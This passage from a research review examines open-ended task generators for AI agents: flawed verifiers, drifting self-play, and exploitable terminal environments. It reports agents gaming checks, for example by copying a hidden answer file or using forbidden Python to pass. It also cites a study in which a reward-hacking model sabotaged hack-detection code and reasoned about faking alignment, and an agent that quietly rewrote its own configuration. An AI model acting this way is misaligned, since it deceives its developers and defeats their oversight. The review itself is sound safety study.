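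Pu and colleagues then let a fraction of the failing programs through, in runs where neither the proposer's reward nor the solver's used the actual output. Accuracy on output prediction was still 65% with 20% of the failing programs admitted, but fell below 1% with 40%. The average over a wider set of problems didn't reflect this collapse and stayed slightly above its starting value. A warning sign appeared in the training data with only 5% admitted, when the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, although test accuracy hardly changed.

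These thresholds are uncertain. Admitting 5% of failing programs from the start did little harm to test accuracy, but starting to admit them after 150 clean steps left it at 48%, against 69% for the run that kept the strict check. The paper reports no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of this is due to chance.

The result also applies only partly to systems like OMNI-EPIC. When the task is to predict a program's output, running the program gives the correct answer, as long as it runs consistently. But an environment can run without errors and still have a success check that measures the wrong distance. *Tool-R0* (2026), which describes agents that write their own tool-use tasks, reports that smaller models occasionally produced tasks that passed the automatic checks but were poor training material.

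### Valid tasks can become useless

Generated tasks can stop being worthwhile even when a reliable verifier checks the solutions. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove 3,323 target theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof. For each unsolved target, a copy of the model called the Conjecturer wrote a simpler related theorem for the Solver to practise on.

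The Conjecturer earned reward for theorems that the Solver could prove only some of the time. A third copy, the Guide, scored each theorem from 0 to 1 for clarity and relevance to the target, and the program multiplied the reward by this score. A theorem of suitable difficulty therefore earned little if it was irrelevant.

Without the Guide, the Conjecturer drifted towards long statements with many alternatives joined by "or". Such statements made up more than 80% of its output, compared with under 10% of the target theorems, and conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The Solver had more provable theorems to practise on but solved fewer targets. With the Guide, the Conjecturer's theorems stayed close in form to the targets over 200 rounds.

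This is some of the best evidence that a model's judgment can keep a generator from drifting, though the Guide judged relevance and clarity rather than novelty. The Guide had a modest effect on the final result. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Writing theorems for particular targets probably mattered more. A version without targets or the Guide did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

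The Guide didn't learn, and Bailey and colleagues expect harder problems to require one that does. *J-Zero* (2026) raises a similar concern that when a model judges the solver's responses, keeping that judge fixed may limit how far the system can improve. J-Zero therefore trains the judge alongside the models that write and answer the tasks.

### Outside data, mastered tasks and audits

New material from outside the loop can dilute inherited flaws. In the illustration, replacing half of the parents with sound outside tasks would lower the long-run exploitable share from 67% to 42%. *DéjàQ* (2026) applies this idea to an archive of problems that a language model repeatedly alters. The paper warns that errors spread when flawed problems keep serving as parents. Its system therefore periodically replaces a small part of the archive and is less likely to pick parents that have been altered many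 times.

Outside data also addresses stagnation, which checks can't prevent. In Pu and colleagues' strictest run, fewer than 1% of late proposals were eligible for training. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system will run out of useful material if it relies only on what its model already contains. *RemoteZero* (2026) reports that performance plateaued after six rounds on a fixed set of geospatial questions, then improved further as the researchers added new ones. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives R-Zero's Challenger human-written examples.

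Setting aside mastered tasks also limits the damage from exploitable tasks, since an agent that has perfected an exploit will pass every time. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) describes a system that returns to mastered tasks less and less often and withholds tasks it diagnoses as impossible or unreliably scored. But treating constant success as mastery may reduce practice on an exploitable task without identifying the flaw.

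A pipeline can even generate harder tasks that keep the flaw. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a pipeline that inspects the environment after repeated failure and makes the task harder after repeated success. This is a sensible way to find impossible tasks, but an exploit would count as success and might survive in the harder version. The pipeline checks every new task before training, so the outcome depends on whether those checks look for exploits.

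Human audits can find flaws that automatic checks miss. Bailey and colleagues read generated theorems during a long trial run and revised the Guide's instructions to penalise the faults they found. But one audit is rarely enough. When Zeng and colleagues attacked command-line tasks, they recorded 3,632 successful exploits, about nine for each exploitable task, and blocking one exploit could leave others open. In an archive, an auditor would also need to examine a flawed task's descendants. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a system that keeps a history of each task family, including problems found during validation, which would make this easier.

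### Tracking flaws through an archive

The closest available measurement suggests that soundness improves across generations. *EvoMCP* (2026) describes a system that uses an agent's failures to develop new tool-use tasks, and reports that the share of valid tasks rose from 78% in the first round to 88% in the third. Three rounds are too few to rule out a later decline, and a valid task can still be exploitable.

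There appears to be no direct evidence on whether flaws accumulate in archives like OMNI-EPIC's. Faldor and colleagues report only how often people agreed with the success checks overall, not how often they agreed in each generation. They trained no robots in their 200-iteration run, so exploitable tasks could not gain an advantage by looking learnable.

A direct test would use the same model and budget to attack a sample of stored tasks from every generation. Comparing the children of exploitable parents with those of sound parents would show whether flaws are inherited, and comparing stored tasks with rejected ones would show whether selection favors flawed tasks. If exploitable parents were no more likely than sound parents to have exploitable children, flaws might still be common, but they wouldn't build up in the way the illustration describes.

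## What do agents learn from environments they can exploit?

An agent trained in exploitable environments can end up less skilled than its rewards suggest, and learning to cheat there can also change how it behaves elsewhere. The measured loss of skill has ranged from almost nothing to a collapse in performance, depending partly on the pattern of errors. The main evidence for the wider change comes from an experiment in which researchers made cheating easy to learn.

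### Terminal agents and the TMax collection

TMax is a public collection of about 14,400 generated environments in which agents work by typing commands. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 check each environment's instructions, verifier and setup files for flaws. It flagged more than 60%, most often because the verifier could accept work that didn't solve the task. The researchers then removed tasks that a GPT-5.4 agent failed twice, which left about 3,500.

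They compared training on this selection with training on 3,500 environments drawn at random from the unfiltered collection. They used an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on recorded demonstrations. The table shows its scores, out of 100, on four outside benchmarks.

| Training | Terminal-Bench-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench-Pro | TerminalWorld-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
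| Demonstrations only | 11.3 | 6.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| Plus 3,500 random environments | 18.6 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 17.7 |
| Plus 3,500 selected environments | 21.8 | 9.7 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 |

The random environments produced three-quarters as much improvement as the selected ones, although most of the collection they came from had been flagged. The gap of 1.7 points is about twice its standard error, with only three seeds per model.

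Flaws probably don't account for the whole gap. The model trained on selected environments also received a penalty for repeating commands, which improved results in a separate test. The selection had also removed some sound tasks because they were too hard. But the selected environments still had flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 15 environments that GPT-5.4 had rated clean, without seeing that rating, and rated only six of them clean. A cleaner selection might have shown a larger benefit.

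Yao and colleagues also trained four newer models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on the selected environments. On average, these models improved 106% more on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% more on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than models trained on all of TMax. This comparison is less controlled because the scores for the full collection come from TMax's own report and the training setups differed slightly.

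### How shortcuts earn rewards

One recorded attempt from the unfiltered collection shows how a flawed environment can reward copying the answer. The agent had to reconstruct the text of a news ticker from a video. Its reconstruction had a similarity of 0.37 to the correct text, and the verifier required 0.85. But the agent had found the correct text in a file it could read, so it copied that and received full reward.

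Another task required a program written entirely in C++. The agent's program kept timing out, so the agent produced the answer with a Python script, which the instructions forbade. The verifier checked that a C++ program existed and that the answer was correct, but never ran the program. In both tasks, the reward encouraged the agent to abandon the assigned work.

Other environments penalised correct work. The task in one was to compute (1 − e^(−2.99)) × 0.7, which is 0.664799 to six decimal places, but the verifier's reference answer was 0.664815.

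An earlier experiment by Yao and colleagues shows that a model can earn higher rewards while losing skill. They trained the model on TermiGen, another collection of generated environments, only about 10% of which GPT-5.4 rated as clean. Half the reward depended on the share of checks passed, and the other half required passing them all. The model's rewards and its scores on similar tasks rose, but its average score on outside benchmarks fell. It had learned to satisfy some of the checks and then declare the task finished.

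This model had learned a narrow range of skills from its demonstrations. When the researchers repeated the training with a model trained on more varied demonstrations, its outside scores improved. They suggest that a model gains less from shortcuts when it can do the tasks as intended. The second model was also trained on nearly six times as many demonstrations, so variety may not be the only cause.

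If this explanation is right, generators that aim at the edge of an agent's ability would produce tasks where any shortcut has the greatest advantage over honest work. For example, on a task that the agent completes honestly in 2% of attempts, a shortcut that always works would earn reward 50 times as often.

### A controlled test of lenient verifiers

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) isolated the effect of lenient verifiers in a small experiment that Rajan cites in the audit of coding environments. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main comparison and the standard for judging it before the training runs. The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. A related project supplies about 105 more tests per problem.

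Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the original tests and another on the further tests. Both copies trained on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five seeds. Zhang then used the stricter tests to score both copies on 292 other problems.

The copy trained on stricter tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to count the result as harmless if the data ruled out a gap of 1.5 points or more, which they did. But during training, the copy with lenient tests earned 8.37 points more reward, so a developer who watched only the reward would have overestimated its ability.

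Some of the extra reward went to programs that the stricter tests had wrongly rejected. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed those tests and classed 48% as incorrect.

How the training method assigns credit helps explain why these errors did so little harm. Under group relative policy optimization, a correct program and a wrong one get the same credit if both pass. Wrong programs get all the credit only when no correct program passes, which happened in 11.9% of groups with at least one pass, judging by the stricter tests. Untrained models also made most of the same errors, so training mainly rewarded existing mistakes.

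Zhang compares these results with a theory by Rad and colleagues (2026), which depends on the quantity

*J* = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

According to the theory, wrong answers become more common during training if *J* is negative and die out if it is positive. MBPP's tests accept some wrong programs, but correct ones pass more often, so *J* is positive. In Zhang's experiments, the share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests fell in one of three model families and stayed flat in the other two. Errors didn't spread, as the theory predicts, but they mostly didn't die out within 400 steps.

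The result may not hold for other kinds of error. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues (2026) in which verifiers consistently accepted particular wrong answers, with effects ranging from a lower plateau to a collapse in performance. The damage depended on the pattern of errors as well as their frequency. Zhang also extended training to 800 steps in two of the model families and found no increase in the errors, but the test on one family could easily have missed a moderate increase.

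MBPP also gives a model few ways to cheat. The model writes one short program and, unlike the agent in the news-ticker task, can't search a computer for the answer. Zhang found no signs of deliberate hacking, and the wrong programs looked like honest attempts. The experiment shows that a small model can tolerate some lenient tests, but not what happens when an agent discovers an exploit and learns to use it.

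### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

Researchers at Anthropic studied deliberate exploitation in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in additional training documents or in its prompt. One way was to end the test program early with a signal that falsely indicated success. They then trained the model in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, which they chose because such methods worked there.

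The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to do worse on tests of other misconduct, which the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When asked simple questions, such as what its goals were, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in about half of its responses.

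After standard safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues found three more effective remedies: preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions tell the model that hacking is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

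The success of inoculation prompting suggests that the harm came largely from how the model interpreted its cheating. A model that cheats against its instructions may learn to see itself as one that breaks rules, whereas a model that has permission to cheat is only following instructions. Zhang similarly notes that the wrong programs in the MBPP experiment didn't involve cheating, although that experiment didn't test for wider misconduct.

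If the distinction is right, environments that accept honest mistakes would mainly make an agent less accurate, while environments that reward copying a hidden answer could also affect its behavior. Some of the agents that Yao and colleagues studied described their shortcuts openly, including one that wrote that it had "just created a hardcoded output file". But the researchers measured only performance on terminal tasks, so it is unknown whether those agents behaved worse elsewhere.

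The Anthropic experiment shows what can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training, because the researchers told the model how to cheat and chose environments where cheating worked. They also didn't compare human-built environments with generated ones. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives some independent support. It found that models trained on examples of hacking harmless tasks also misbehaved in other ways.

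Repairing an environment may not undo what a model learned by exploiting it. Zhang describes a 2026 experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which the rate of hacking fell to 3% under an accurate reward, but the model retained the ability to hack. A low rate of hacking after repairs is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the ability.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The pause doesn't show whether people or models had built those environments.

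### Creativity and control

A developer can inspect a fixed set of environments before training starts, but not the ones a generator adds during training. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether an open-ended process can be made safe without losing its creativity. This concern comes from within the field, since Clune and Lehman also worked on POET and OMNI.

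Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything. In the other, a central agency assigns their work and restricts what they share. The open society is more likely to make the necessary discoveries, but it might also spread knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons. They don't claim to know the best arrangement between these extremes.

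They distinguish three levels at which the aims of an open-ended system can differ. Their main example is biological evolution, treated as if its purpose were to produce beneficial intelligence. The last column of the table applies the same distinction to OMNI-EPIC.

| Level | Evolution | OMNI-EPIC |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective: what the designer wants | Beneficial intelligence | Robots that keep gaining worthwhile skills |
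| Explicit incentives: what the search selects for | Survival and reproduction | New tasks that pass a judge and a success check |
| Agent incentives: what the agent comes to pursue | Food, sex and other desires | Whatever earned reward, such as driving into a delivery zone without the cube |

In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive usually measures the goal directly, as accuracy does for a classifier. The incentive in open-ended search is often based on a guess about what will eventually lead to good results. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that open-ended search systems may be harder to control.

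They also argue that it can be desirable for the agent's incentives to differ from the search's. People use birth control and pursue art, justice and friendship, although none of these maximises reproduction. Much of what people value exists because they don't simply pursue evolution's incentives. An AI system that could reflect on its incentives might similarly reject a trivial or harmful one.

This is little comfort to a developer, however. Humans judge the result of evolution by human values, so they naturally approve of having departed from its incentives. An AI system that abandoned its developer's incentives might likewise produce a result that fits its own values, whether or not people approve of it.

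### Safety checks that expire

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that testing an open-ended system once isn't enough. They start from Hughes and colleagues' definition, in which an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict later. They then define the estimated risk of a future output *A* as

R_t(*A*) = E[h(*A*) | M_t],

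where h is the harm that the output causes and M_t is what the observer has learned by time *t*. An output counts as acceptably safe if its estimated risk is no greater than a chosen limit. A safety certificate fails if the observer approves one output but a later one exceeds the limit.

This describes how a certificate could fail, but it doesn't prove that one will. A new maze can be hard to predict but harmless, and Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. Under the definition, an observer who keeps learning also gets better at predicting later outputs, which is a reason to test repeatedly. But the observer may not learn to recognise a danger before an agent acts on it.

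Some reported examples come from agents that partly resemble open-ended systems. In one, the assistant OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The case shows how an agent can drift after its initial checks, but it did not involve generated training environments.

MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence that safety results can become outdated. Misconduct rose during training, and chat-like tests later missed behaviour that appeared in agent tasks. But the model trained on a selected group of existing environments, so the problem can arise without open-ended generation. A generator could make the problem harder to manage by continually changing what the tests need to cover.

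Sheth and colleagues also point out that components that are safe individually can cause harm together. In a system like OMNI-EPIC, the task generator, the judge and the learning robot could each work as intended and still produce a harmful sequence of tasks. The cause would be hard to trace because small early differences can change everything that follows.

Hughes and colleagues, who argue that open-endedness is essential for superhuman AI, accept many of these concerns. They warn that undirected systems could create knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses, and that the danger is greater when a system acts immediately on what it discovers. They propose treating open-ended search as a very ambitious form of exploration, so that developers could adapt existing methods for limiting dangerous actions during learning or penalising side effects.

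These methods are better at controlling what an agent does during training than what it learns. An agent could practise breaking into simulated computers without causing any damage and still learn to attack real ones.

### Could a judge of interestingness favour dangerous skills?

A model of interestingness could favour dangerous skills because it compares each task with those already in the archive. If the archive contains no tasks about bypassing security controls, the first such task will look new. It may also be learnable, and useful for testing computer systems. OMNI-EPIC's judge can approve a task that has just one of several qualities, including novelty and usefulness, but safety is not one of them.

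The foundation models involved may provide some protection, since developers often train them to refuse harmful requests. But a sequence of harmless-looking tasks could build a dangerous skill. An agent might learn to map a network, find outdated software and write scripts in separate tasks, each with a legitimate use. A judge that evaluates one proposal at a time may miss how the tasks combine.

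There is little direct evidence on whether the judge's preferences lead agents towards dangerous skills. Neither the OMNI nor the OMNI-EPIC experiments measured this, and their simple games and simulated robots provide little evidence about agents that can write software or use the internet.

Developers could also use a judge to control what agents learn, because they can state its criteria in ordinary language. They could tell it to reject tasks that teach harmful skills, and to consider the whole archive when deciding. In Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving system, a model that scored problems for relevance and clarity stopped the generator from drifting towards useless ones. Harmfulness may be harder to judge, since the same skill can be used for defence or attack, and a generator trained to satisfy the judge might learn to disguise what its tasks teach.

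Developers could test whether the same dangerous skills keep appearing by running the same generator several times with an ordinary judge, a judge that also considers harm, and no judge. Ecoffet and colleagues ask a related question about evolution: would it produce similar results if it ran again? They describe the evidence as mixed. Developers would need to test the trained agents as well as read the task descriptions, because an agent that exploits its environment may learn something the description doesn't mention.
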